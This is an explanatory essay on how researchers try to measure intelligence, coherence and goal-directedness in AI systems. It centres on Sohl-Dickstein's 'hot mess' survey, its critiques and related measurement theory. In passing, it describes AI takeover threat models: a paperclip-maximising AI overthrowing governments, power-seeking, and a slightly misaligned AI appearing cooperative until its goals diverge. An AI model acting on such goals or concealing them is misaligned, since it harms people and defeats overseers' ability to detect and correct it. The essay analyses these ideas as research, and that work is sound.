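# Measuring intelligence, coherence and goal-directedness: how vague ideas about agency are made testable

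## Which vague words does the argument for AI risk depend on?

AI safety researchers ascribe intelligence, coherence and goal-directedness to machines, animals and people when they try to predict how a very capable AI system would behave. Roughly, an intelligent system solves hard problems, a coherent one acts consistently towards its goals, and a goal-directed one behaves in ways that can be explained by its pursuit of a goal. None of these words has an agreed definition or unit of measurement. Yet one of the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on all three, and researchers have tried several ways to quantify them.

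In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, set out to test one assumption of the argument for AI risk by experiment. His blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, acknowledges that the argument's terms are "fuzzy human concepts that we use in imprecise ways", and that people's readings of them vary wildly. He still asked colleagues to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models, because the argument relies on the same fuzzy concepts. That defence is partly fair, but using the same words in the test and the argument doesn't show that they have the same meaning in both.

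### The argument in four steps

Sohl-Dickstein's sketch of the argument (the "risk argument" from here on) goes like this:

1. By scaling up and improving AI models, people will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by people or by the models themselves, will produce superintelligent machines, much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
3. Superintelligent machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their makers programmed or trained into them.
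4. If that goal departs even slightly from human values, the outcome will be disastrous, because for a powerful enough machine extreme actions, such as overthrowing human civilisation, are useful intermediate steps in many plans.

The standard example is an AI that a paperclip company orders to maximise production. The AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth in robotic factories because doing so makes the most paperclips.

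Steps 1 and 2 depend on the word "intelligent", which is vague. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a machine only as smart as a human might also qualify as superintelligent if it thought orders of magnitude faster, so "intelligent" covers both how well and how fast a system thinks.

Step 3 relies on the idea of "goal-directed" in the phrase "whatever goal". It assumes that the machine has a goal and makes a claim only about how well the machine achieves it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) states the assumption as a separate premise, that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. She then objects that the word may change its meaning between premises. Companies have reason to build systems that are goal-directed in the mild sense that they get things done with little supervision. But most goals are deadly only if a system is goal-directed in a stronger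 sense, with a zealous drive to control the universe. An argument that establishes only the mild sense therefore doesn't show that most goals would be deadly.

The word "coherent" does not appear in the four steps, but Sohl-Dickstein reads it into step 3. A machine that worked towards making paperclips one day and undid the work the next would not take over the world to make them, so he thinks the step assumes that superintelligent machines will also be what he calls *supercoherent*, behaving much more coherently than any human or human institution. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-wrote, puts the same assumption in terms of time: dangerous systems must have the wrong objective and also "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon". Not everyone agrees that the argument needs this assumption. Jakub, in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*,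 would instead ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment.

Step 4 also depends on a vague word, "power". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the idea that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He finds some truth in it, but also that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

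### A thermostat, a chess program and a committee

The three words are easy to confuse because the qualities they describe tend to go together in a capable, determined person, but other things can have one of these qualities without the others.

A thermostat has almost no intelligence, but its behaviour fits a single fixed aim, because it turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. By the everyday notion of coherence, it is more coherent than any human. It is goal-directed only in a thin sense, because if someone opens a window, all it can do is add more heat. Grace puts it at one end of a spectrum. Further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows, and far beyond that is a system that upgrades the house, buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

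A chess program is much more capable than the thermostat, though only at chess. It is also coherent and more fully goal-directed, since it finds another way to win when an opponent blocks its plan. It still threatens nobody, because its goal ends with the game. Grace similarly argues that a person who cares most about winning their current timed game should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. The zeal that step 4 requires takes a goal that reaches far into the future, as well as competence and consistency.

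Suppose a committee is made up of quarrelling experts, each of whom is brilliant and knows what she wants. The committee funds a project in March, cuts it in June and commissions a report in September on why it failed. If intelligence means what the members collectively know and can work out, the committee is highly intelligent but very incoherent. Whether it counts as goal-directed depends on whether the term is applied to the individual members, who all have clear goals, or to the committee as a whole, which hardly does. Real organisations need not be like this. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that internal rules may let a corporation harness many people towards a more coherent goal than they could manage alone.

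Grace also imagines a household robot that gets reliable results without pursuing a goal. It consists of a vast number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north", and with enough well-chosen reflexes it would tidy the house every day. But no part of it searches for ways to make the house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange new ways to tidy or to manage in an unfamiliar building. She calls systems like this "weak pseudo-agents" and doubts that economic incentives generally favour anything much further along the spectrum.

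### Utility functions and policies

Decision theory has the most exact version of "pursuing a goal consistently". A *utility function* $u$ gives every outcome a number, so that preferring one outcome to another means giving it the higher number. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs the outcomes of each available action $a$ by their probabilities and picks the action with the largest sum:

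$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

For an idealised thermostat, $u$ could be minus the distance between the room's temperature and 68 degrees.

Some patterns of choice don't fit any utility function. Grace's example is an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. A utility function would have to assign apples a number greater than itself. These preferences are incoherent in a strict sense, and the incoherence is harder to repair than it looks. If the entity notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples.

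A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a\mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. It describes behaviour without mentioning goals. The thermostat's policy is to switch on the heat with probability 1 whenever the reading is below 68. A language model's policy gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far.

An observer who watches a system for long enough can estimate its policy, at least in the situations that came up, but has to infer its utility function. The reflex robot and a robot that plans could follow the same policy in every room of the house where anyone tested them, and differ only in a building that neither has seen. This matters because the risk argument is mostly about how systems will behave in situations where nobody has tested them.

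Grace also says that exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it, including humans. If she is right, the answer to "is it a utility maximiser?" is no for every system, and the useful question is how close a system comes, which has to be measured.

### From a vague word to a number

An *operationalisation* is a rule that says what to observe and compute in order to give a concept a value. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that does this in stages. It starts from the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. Researchers narrow this to one explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and apply the instrument to get measurements. For coherence, the definition might be "gives the same answer when asked the same question again", the instrument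 might be a set of questions with a scoring script, and the measurement might be 83%. Keeping the stages separate helps researchers avoid mistaking a disagreement about the definition for one about the script.

Often the instrument records a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes income as a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but even income must be measured with care. The paper cites a British benefits system that added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

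A measure can be unreliable or invalid. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same answer. *Validity* is the degree to which the measure captures the concept it is named after. Hat size, for example, would be a reliable measure of intelligence but not a valid one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that an AI benchmark can likewise give the same score every time while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to cover.

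AI research has a poor record on validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The review had its own reliability problem. On a sample of 46 articles that two people coded, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

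Vague notions can still become good measures, as temperature did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, people began with crude and ambiguous ways of ordering objects from hot to cold. They then developed thermoscopes, which show warmer or colder without a number, and eventually thermometers.

Measuring temperature in numbers required fixed points, which were hard to find. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* retells the story from Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the problem in 1776, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

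Thermometers that agree at fixed points can still disagree between them. In Chang's figures, as reported in NYU lecture notes, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, you would already need a thermometer you trust.

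The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault partly avoided this problem in the nineteenth century by testing only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another when he varied their construction. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This showed that air thermometers were more reliable, but it didn't prove that their readings were correct. The case for their validity came from theory, after William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) defined an absolute scale through the physics of heat and his work with Joule connected that scale to actual gas thermometers.

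Coherence may be less like temperature than like poverty, which the encyclopedia entry also covers. Some philosophers hold that concepts such as poverty have too many sides for any single scale. Forcing them onto one loses part of their meaning, so it is better to report several measures side by side. Sohl-Dickstein could name candidate proxies for intelligence: parameter count or training compute for AI models, brain size relative to body size for animals, and IQ for people. But he thought that finding the right measures of coherence would be a major research contribution on its own.

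### Two predictions

What these measurements are meant to settle is whether smarter systems become more coherent or less.

In an essay for AI Impacts, Grace (2021) reconstructed the argument that AI systems will become more coherent, without endorsing every step. According to this argument, an agent does best, whatever it cares about, by assigning consistent values to outcomes and maximising them. An advanced AI will be heavily optimised to make good choices, through its training, its own efforts and competition with other systems, so it will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards. It will therefore become fairly coherent, up to the point where the drawbacks of more coherence outweigh the benefits, and perhaps coherent enough that humans cannot anticipate its remaining lapses. The argument gives the direction of change but not its speed. In her 2022 essay, Grace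 notes that the pressure towards coherence has some finite strength, and that how fast it would change a given system is an empirical question.

Sohl-Dickstein proposes the opposite in his *hot mess* hypothesis: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." Humans, for example, seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly sabotage themselves. He argues that when language models misbehave, their actions are ill-conceived and vary with the phrasing of the prompt or the random seed, and almost never serve a rival goal. More generally, he argues that acting only to serve one utility function is a very strong constraint on behaviour, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex. This expectation is an intuition rather than a derivation, and he allows that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour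 and use their intelligence to become more coherent.

A supercoherent AI system with a slightly wrong goal could seem cooperative until its goal and human interests diverged. An incoherent system would cause harm more like industrial accidents, and its defects would be obvious at every stage of development.

The two sides may not disagree. The argument from cost concerns *preference coherence*, the degree to which a system's choices fit one utility function, while Sohl-Dickstein's examples are mostly about erratic and self-defeating behaviour. A model could rank apples, bananas and pears without circular preferences whenever asked, and still fail at a long programming task in a different way on each attempt.

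## What happened when scientists ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models?

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein had no test that could measure either kind of consistency in an ant, a government and a language model, so he relied on human judgement. He recruited 14 acquaintances by email or chat. All had a PhD or were working on one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both.

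Four of the 14 subjects each listed a different kind of entity: well-known machine-learning models of varying capability, non-human organisms, well-known people of varying intelligence, and institutions such as corporations, governments and non-profits. Five subjects then sorted all 60 listed entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The person who listed the organisms also sorted by intelligence, so the 14 subjects filled 15 roles. Hägele and colleagues, who restate the design in an appendix to their 2026 paper, give the number of subjects as 15.

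A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, called it absurd to ask whether ants or sloths are more consistent agents. The same commenter thought that anyone in the survey was nowhere near able to say what ResNet-18, a small image classifier, wants.

### The two questions

The intelligence question was about capability and "explicitly not about competence". Sohl-Dickstein told the raters to ignore, as far as they could, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence, so a brilliant procrastinator should rank as high as an equally brilliant person who finishes things. This helps separate intelligence from coherence, because people who use their intelligence well are presumably more coherent than people who waste it. If the raters had counted effective use, the intelligence and coherence rankings would probably have looked more alike.

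Sohl-Dickstein worded the question about coherence in several ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous. He asked how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function", how well it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". This may have made the question more ambiguous instead. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique of the later paper, argues that the wordings describe at least two different things, and the raters did disagree far more about coherence than about intelligence.

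For AI models, he added that raters should consider how a model behaves on the tasks people use it for, not during training. Developers often train a model on an explicit objective, which could make it seem to pursue one goal perfectly, but people then use it where that objective no longer applies. For example, a language model's original training objective has little in common with almost any task people later use it for.

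To guard against bias, he also didn't tell the subjects his hypothesis, used their lists instead of choosing examples himself, and shuffled the starting order for each rater. Nobody rated both attributes, because a rater who thinks of clever things as chaotic could have let that belief influence both rankings.

Using separate groups to judge intelligence and coherence doesn't protect against a stereotype that both groups share, though. If five scientists think of humans as the smartest animals, and six of their peers think of humans as incoherent, the survey will show a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence whether or not humans are less coherent than other animals.

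### From sorted lists to a graph

Each rater's list gives every entity a position. Sohl-Dickstein averaged the positions across raters and computed a standard error, which indicates how far the average might move with a different set of similar raters. For $n$ raters whose positions have standard deviation $s$, it is

$$SE=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the five intelligence raters put an octopus at positions 10, 14, 12, 20 and 9. Its average is 13, with a standard error of about 1.9. If the six coherence raters put it at 5, 50, 12, 41, 30 and 24, its average is 27, with a standard error of about 7. On the graph, the octopus is one point with a short error bar for intelligence and a long one for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reports that in the real data the error bars were smaller than the trend, even though the raters disagreed about coherence.

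The rankings give only the order of the entities, so the gap between the 20th and 21st might be tiny or enormous. The graph can therefore show that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises, but not how steeply.

### What the rankings showed

Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group, as the hot mess hypothesis predicts. But as another commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out, the survey found a negative relationship between ratings of intelligence and coherence, not between the qualities themselves. *Judged coherence* is a better name for what the survey measured.

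When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all the categories together, judged coherence fell as judged intelligence rose within each one, but the categories formed separate lines. At the same level of intelligence, AI models were judged far less coherent than living creatures. Humans already seem horribly incoherent to him, so he thinks an AI model that is about as incoherent but much less intelligent is doing badly.

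He suggests that evolution might explain the gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to increase their fitness. But he notes that evolution does not reliably reward coherence. Sexual selection, for example, can produce traits such as the peacock's tail, which help one male outcompete another but make the species less fit. If selection also favours coherence in institutions, those that have survived longest should be more coherent than others of equal intelligence, a prediction that researchers could test.

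The offsets make it harder to extrapolate to superintelligence, because the forecast depends on which of the several lines a future AI system would belong to, or whether it would start a new one. Sohl-Dickstein says that if corporations really are smarter or more coherent than individual people, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful.

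He also published the anonymised data. One commenter in the LessWrong thread looked through it and reported that the AI models ranked lower for intelligence, on average, than everything else, including the ant and the oak tree, and that only two of the five raters put GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, above the oak. Some raters may therefore have been deciding whether software counts as intelligent at all, rather than how intelligent each model was. The AI results also cover only systems that existed by March 2023, as a handful of scientists saw them then.

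The same reader found that the rankings of humans alone give the hypothesis little support. Sohl-Dickstein includes humans among the groups in which coherence falls with intelligence, but he plotted them together with other living creatures, so the downward slope could come mostly from the other species and from the gap between them and us. The list of people was also a poor test because it ran only from about median intelligence upwards, as the person who compiled it was uncomfortable naming anyone widely seen as unusually stupid. A relationship is harder to see in a narrow range. For example, height matters a lot in basketball, but much less if you look only at professional players. Outsiders can't judge the rankings for themselves, because Sohl-Dickstein promised to keep the people unnamed so that raters would be honest, and he disclosed only that Elon Musk was one of them.

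### Fictional characters and other hard comparisons

The list of people originally included fictional characters. Before the sorting began, Sohl-Dickstein told the list's author that he would analyse them separately, because traits that go together in real people might not go together in invented ones. He feared that their rankings would show a clear but unrealistic pattern, but they were overwhelmingly noisy. Some raters grouped the characters with humans, some gave them the lowest possible intelligence, and some put them among the organisations. The question didn't specify whether to rate a brilliant fictional detective as a genius or as someone who doesn't exist. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that these rankings could not be interpreted and left them out of his results.

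Organisations caused a similar problem. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual person, because organisations consist of people and the rater didn't know how else to compare them. Only five raters ranked intelligence, so one rater's rule has a large effect on the averages. If four raters put a charity at position 30 and the fifth puts it at 55, its average rises from 30 to 35, and the averages of all the other organisations rise in a similar way.

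This is a reason to trust the results within categories more than the differences between categories. For the single-category graphs, Sohl-Dickstein ranked the entities again using only their order within the category, so a rater who moved all the organisations up together had no effect on those graphs. The reader who examined the data disliked this step because the raters had sorted all 60 entities together, not in batches. Re-ranking loses information. For example, ten organisations that a rater considered almost identical end up spread evenly across the whole scale. But it also removes comparisons between categories, which raters seem to have found hardest.

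### Could the trend be an artefact?

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because it collects the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. He hopes his subjects were unusually well qualified to judge AI models and biological intelligence, but their training gives them no special insight into corporations or governments.

A more worrying possibility, he adds, is that people may fail to see the point of clever behaviour. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but because crows are smarter, we understand fewer of their actions, and a well-motivated action that nobody understands looks random. A commenter in the LessWrong thread similarly suggests that more intelligent agents often have more goals and more ways of reaching them, which makes them harder to predict even if they are more goal-directed than simpler agents. If either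 explanation is right, adding more human raters wouldn't help, since they would all make the same mistake.

Another commenter suspects that the trend among organisations comes from how they were chosen. Suppose that intelligence and coherence are unrelated, and that of 100 organisations, 25 have both qualities, 25 are only intelligent, 25 are only coherent and 25 have neither. Organisations with neither quality are unlikely to become well known, so people asked to list organisations wouldn't think of them. Among the remaining 75, all 25 incoherent organisations are intelligent, but only half of the 50 coherent ones are. The sample therefore shows a negative relationship that doesn't exist in the population.

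The lists of people and AI models could have the same flaw, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. The commenter doesn't think this flaw explains the trend among animals and plants, since nobody had to choose those for their success. The bigger doubt about that trend is what the raters took coherence to mean.

Given these problems, the survey is reasonable evidence about how a small group of scientists sees the world, but weak evidence about whether more capable AI systems will be coherent. Hägele and colleagues did not strengthen this evidence when they reported the survey alongside their own experiments in 2026. They reused the original rankings, inverted the coherence positions and labelled the result "error-incoherence", which elsewhere in their paper means the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between repeated attempts. The raters in 2023 did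 not measure this. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls it "unserious" to present the survey as a separate line of evidence. That is harsh, because the 2026 paper's appendix openly describes the survey's origin, but the relabelling does make human impressions look like a measurement of errors.

### A better survey

One of the improvements Sohl-Dickstein proposed is to replace the sorting task with pairwise comparisons, such as "Is an ostrich or an ant smarter?" Sorting 60 items takes a long time, and an entity's position depends on what else is on the list. If someone added 20 insects, everything above them would move up 20 places without having changed.

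The answers to pairwise questions can be turned into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses, an idea he credits to David Dohan, one of the 14 subjects. In the usual chess version, if entities $A$ and $B$ have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that $A$ wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If the ostrich scores 1600 and the ant 1400, about 76% of raters should say that the ostrich is smarter. So a gap between scores has a definite meaning, unlike a gap between positions in a list. Sixty entities make 1,770 pairs, but no rater has to judge them all. Raters can answer as many questions as they like and stick to what they know about, so the study can include many more entities than anyone would want to sort in one sitting.

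However, Elo scores would not show whether raters agreed on what coherence means. If half the raters took it to mean having a single purpose and the other half took it to mean not undermining oneself, an oak tree and a well-run company might each win half of their comparisons. They would then get equal scores, just as if everyone had agreed that they were equally coherent.

His proposal that researchers write more precise definitions and deliberately vary the wording of the coherence question therefore matters more. Finding one wording on which raters agree would not be enough, because the relationship with intelligence might differ under another. If the trend appeared when the question was about pursuing a single goal but disappeared when it was about self-sabotage, we would learn which sense of coherence, if any, the hot mess hypothesis is true of.

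He also recommends more varied raters and entities, and more attributes, including trustworthiness, benevolence and how much damage an entity can do. He would preregister the study, publishing the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data so that nobody could choose the analysis to suit the result. He had done this informally for the fictional characters. Preregistration would have settled whether to re-rank the entities within each category and whether to plot humans separately.

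### Counting hours instead of asking people

He thinks it would be even better to replace opinions with measurements. Proxies for intelligence already exist, but he had to sketch new measures of coherence. For AI models, he suggests testing whether performance holds up when the task description or random seed changes slightly. A footnote restates the whole hypothesis in terms of the statistics of error. For organisms and organisations, he proposes measuring how they use a scarce resource.

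A researcher would start by identifying what limits the entity. For a living thing this might be time, food, sunlight, water or usable nitrogen, and for an organisation it might be money, time or staff numbers. The researcher would then estimate how much of it goes on activities with no direct link to survival and reproduction, or to the organisation's mission:

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{amount spent off-mission}}{\text{total amount spent}}$$

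If a charity's staff work 1,000 hours in a month and spend 300 of them off-mission, its score is 0.3. Unlike a position in a ranking, this score does not depend on which other charities are in the study.

The score depends on what counts as off-mission. Suppose the staff spent another 100 hours raising funds. Fundraising doesn't feed anyone, but the charity would close without it. If those hours also count as off-mission, the score rises to 0.4. Sohl-Dickstein lists fundraising among the cases without a clear answer, along with sexual signalling, learning and play in animals.

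Such choices can change the ranking as well as the scores. For example, a second charity might live off an endowment, do no fundraising, and spend 350 of its 1,000 hours off-mission. It would score 0.35 either way, making it less coherent than the first charity if fundraising counts as part of the mission and more coherent if it doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein hopes the overall trend will be large enough to hold up despite such choices, and says testing this must be part of the research.

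He doesn't discuss two further difficulties. First, the measure can miss self-sabotage, which is a large part of what he means by a hot mess. If a team spends 500 hours building a feature and another 500 removing it, all 1,000 hours count as work on the product, so the incoherence score is 0. Second, the measure assumes that the goal of living things is to survive and reproduce. A mathematician who devotes her life to number theory and has no children would score as highly incoherent, although few people pursue anything more consistently. A species clever enough to find its food in two hours a day has more time for things like mathematics, so the measure might link intelligence with incoherence largely because of how it defines the goal.

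Even a perfect incoherence score would not measure how much an entity can get done. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Using hours as a crude stand-in for capability, the charity with 1,000 hours and a score of 0.3 puts 700 hours into its mission. One with 10,000 hours and a score of 0.6 puts in 4,000, despite being twice as incoherent. Similarly, a more intelligent AI system could be less coherent and still be better at achieving its goals, if its total capability grew faster than its coherence fell. He thinks researchers can and should test this by measuring effective capability directly.

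## Why do people agree about intelligence but not about coherence?

Sohl-Dickstein compared the rankings from every pair of raters who had answered the same question (10 pairs for intelligence and 15 for coherence). The intelligence rankings were similar, even across different kinds of entities, but the coherence rankings often differed widely. He wrote that this disagreement "should make us suspicious of exactly what we are measuring", since the raters may have interpreted the question differently.

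Alternatively, the raters may all have read the question the same way and found it hard to answer. In that case, more raters would give a better estimate of the quality they were all judging. But if they were judging different qualities, more raters would only give a more precise average of qualities that shouldn't be combined.

### Comparing two lists

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 when they are identical, -1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when knowing one is little help in guessing the other. In the most common version, Spearman's, $d_i$ is the difference between the positions that two raters gave entity $i$, and $n$ is the number of entities:

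$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose Ann ranks a human, a dog, an octopus, an ant and an oak tree from 1 to 5 in that order. Ben's ranking is the same except that he swaps the human with the dog and the ant with the oak. Four entities differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$.

Cara gives them positions 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3. Her positions differ from Ann's by 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 22, so the correlation is $1-132/120=-0.1$, which means Ann's list is almost no help in guessing Cara's.

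### What averaging hides

Averaging Ann's list with Ben's gives the five entities 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 4.5, which are nearly as spread out as either list alone. Averaging Ann's with Cara's gives 2.5, 1.5, 4, 3 and 4, which have half the variance of the averages for Ann and Ben. If Cara had exactly reversed Ann's order, every entity would have averaged 3.

This happens with any number of raters. If positions in a single list have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average correlation between pairs of raters is $\bar{r}$, then the average positions from $n$ raters have standard deviation

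$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\bar{r}}{n}}$$

The positions in a ranking of 60 entities have a standard deviation of about 17. With six raters, the average positions have a standard deviation of about 16 if the raters correlate at 0.8, 10 if they correlate at 0.2, and 7 if they don't correlate at all. Disagreement therefore moves the average positions closer to the middle of the graph. An entity may end up there because every rater put it near the middle, or because half put it near the top and half near the bottom.

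A long error bar can reveal the second case when there are few raters, but the bar shrinks as more raters are added, whatever the reason for their disagreement. Suppose 50 raters put a company at position 10 because it pursues profit single-mindedly, and 50 others put it at position 50 because its departments obstruct each other. The average is 30 and the standard error is only 2, although no rater put the company near 30.

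Average ratings can also show a trend when raters are judging different qualities. If half the raters judge a quality that falls steadily with intelligence, and the other half judge a quality unrelated to intelligence, the averages will still fall, at half the rate. So the survey's small error bars are some evidence that similar raters would produce a similar slope, but they don't show that the six raters were judging the same thing.

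### Three questions in one

The three parts of the coherence question (having a single fixed utility function, having self-consistent goals and not undermining oneself) can rank the same entities differently, even though they sound like paraphrases of each other.

Take a thermostat that controls both a heater and an air conditioner, a large company that sells phones and funds a museum, and a woman who resolves every January to quit smoking and starts again every February.

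The thermostat is the most coherent by the first test, because "keep the room at 68 degrees" explains everything it does. The smoker may come next, if a utility function that values immediate relief far more than future health predicts most of what she does. The company changes strategy with every new chief executive, so no fixed utility function fits its behavior well.

The company ranks higher if the test is whether goals are consistent with each other, because selling phones doesn't conflict with funding a museum. The smoker drops to last place because she wants both to smoke and to quit.

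If the thermostat leaves no gap between the temperatures at which it heats and cools, the heater overshoots slightly and triggers the air conditioner, which overshoots in turn and triggers the heater again. The two undo each other's work all day, so this thermostat undermines itself more than the smoker or the company does. The smoker undoes one resolution a year but otherwise runs her life well, and most of the company's projects build on earlier ones.

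| Test | Thermostat | Company | Smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits one fixed utility function | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Has self-consistent goals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Doesn't undermine itself | 3 | 1 | 2 |

You could dispute some of these placements. For example, someone who thinks profit explains everything the company does would rank it above the smoker on the first test. But if the table is right, two careful raters, one relying on the first test and the other on the third, would rank the three in opposite orders, a rank correlation of -1. Averaging all three rows gives the thermostat 1.7, the company 2 and the smoker 2.3, which makes them look about equally coherent.

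We don't know whether the six raters split like this. Each of them handed in a single list, so we can't tell which part of the question anyone relied on.

### Eight senses of "coherence"

Coherence has other meanings outside the survey. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes it as how well an entity's parts work together, compared with how well they could work together if slightly rearranged. By this standard, the commenter thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Similarly, a student who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve more problems than before, but her knowledge is less well integrated.

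In the same discussion, a researcher who worked on the 2026 paper agrees that calling its subject "coherence" caused confusion. The researcher says error-incoherence depends on whether a model's errors repeat across attempts, which is different from how few errors it makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are similar.

Studies of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, use "coherence" in yet another way. Some of these studies test whether narrow fine-tuning makes a model harmful in general. To exclude gibberish, the researchers have another model score each answer for coherence from 0 to 100.

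| Sense of "coherence" | One-line test |
|---|---|
| Fit to one utility function | Does one fixed scoring of outcomes explain what it does? |
| Self-consistent goals | Could it achieve all its goals together? |
| No self-undermining | Does it avoid undoing its own work? |
| Parts in step | Would small rearrangements of its parts gain little? |
| Few errors | Does it usually get things right? |
| Same error across attempts | When it fails a task twice, does it fail in the same way? |
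| Same error within one attempt | Do the mistakes in one piece of work resemble each other? |
| Text that makes sense | Can a reader follow the answer, even if it is wrong? |

The three senses that concern errors are easy to confuse, but a person can meet one without meeting the others. Suppose two students take the same 100-question test twice. Maya gets 95 right both times but misses a different five questions each time. Tom gets 60 right and gives the same 40 wrong answers both times. Maya makes fewer errors, but Tom's are more consistent across attempts. A third student might misread every minus sign as a plus on Monday and make a different mistake throughout the test on Tuesday, so his errors are consistent within each attempt but not across them.

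Papers differ even on what seems the simplest meaning of coherence, that a text makes sense. The scoring instructions in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) give 0 to text that isn't valid English and 100 to an answer that shows clear understanding and no sign of confusion, even if it is completely incorrect. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead gives 100 to answers that are "clear, relevant, well-structured", and counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores above 50 for coherence and low for alignment with human values. A clear plan to rob a bank could score well on either scale. If a fine-tuned model loses coherence in this sense, its answers have become garbled, which is little evidence about whether it has consistent goals.

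Whether the hot mess hypothesis is plausible can also depend on which meaning of coherence is used. If coherence means making few errors, it should usually rise with intelligence, because solving more problems correctly is much of what people mean by intelligence. If it means fitting one simple utility function, it could easily fall, because a more intelligent entity can take up more kinds of projects. Two people who agree on every fact about an AI system could therefore still disagree about whether it became more coherent as it improved.

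### People differ even about finches

Psychologists have measured how much people's concepts vary, using words much less contentious than "coherence". Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about ten animals and the other half about ten American politicians. Each participant got one target and 36 pairs of alternatives, with a typical question being whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin.

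Participants answered every question twice. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing, but two different people agreed on average only 50% of the time. The coherence survey doesn't allow this comparison because its six raters sorted the list only once. If each rater roughly reproduced their own order a month later, their disagreement would probably come from stable differences in how they understood coherence. If they couldn't, the question was more likely just hard for them to answer.

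To estimate how many versions of each concept there were, Marti and colleagues sorted the participants into clusters with a statistical model. The model adds a cluster only when it explains the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity. It also allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves, so ordinary inconsistency shouldn't produce extra clusters. With up to 100 participants per word, the team found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. They then applied a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, and concluded that at least ten to thirty versions of even common nouns exist in the population.

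A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar numbers. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. According to the paper, they may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

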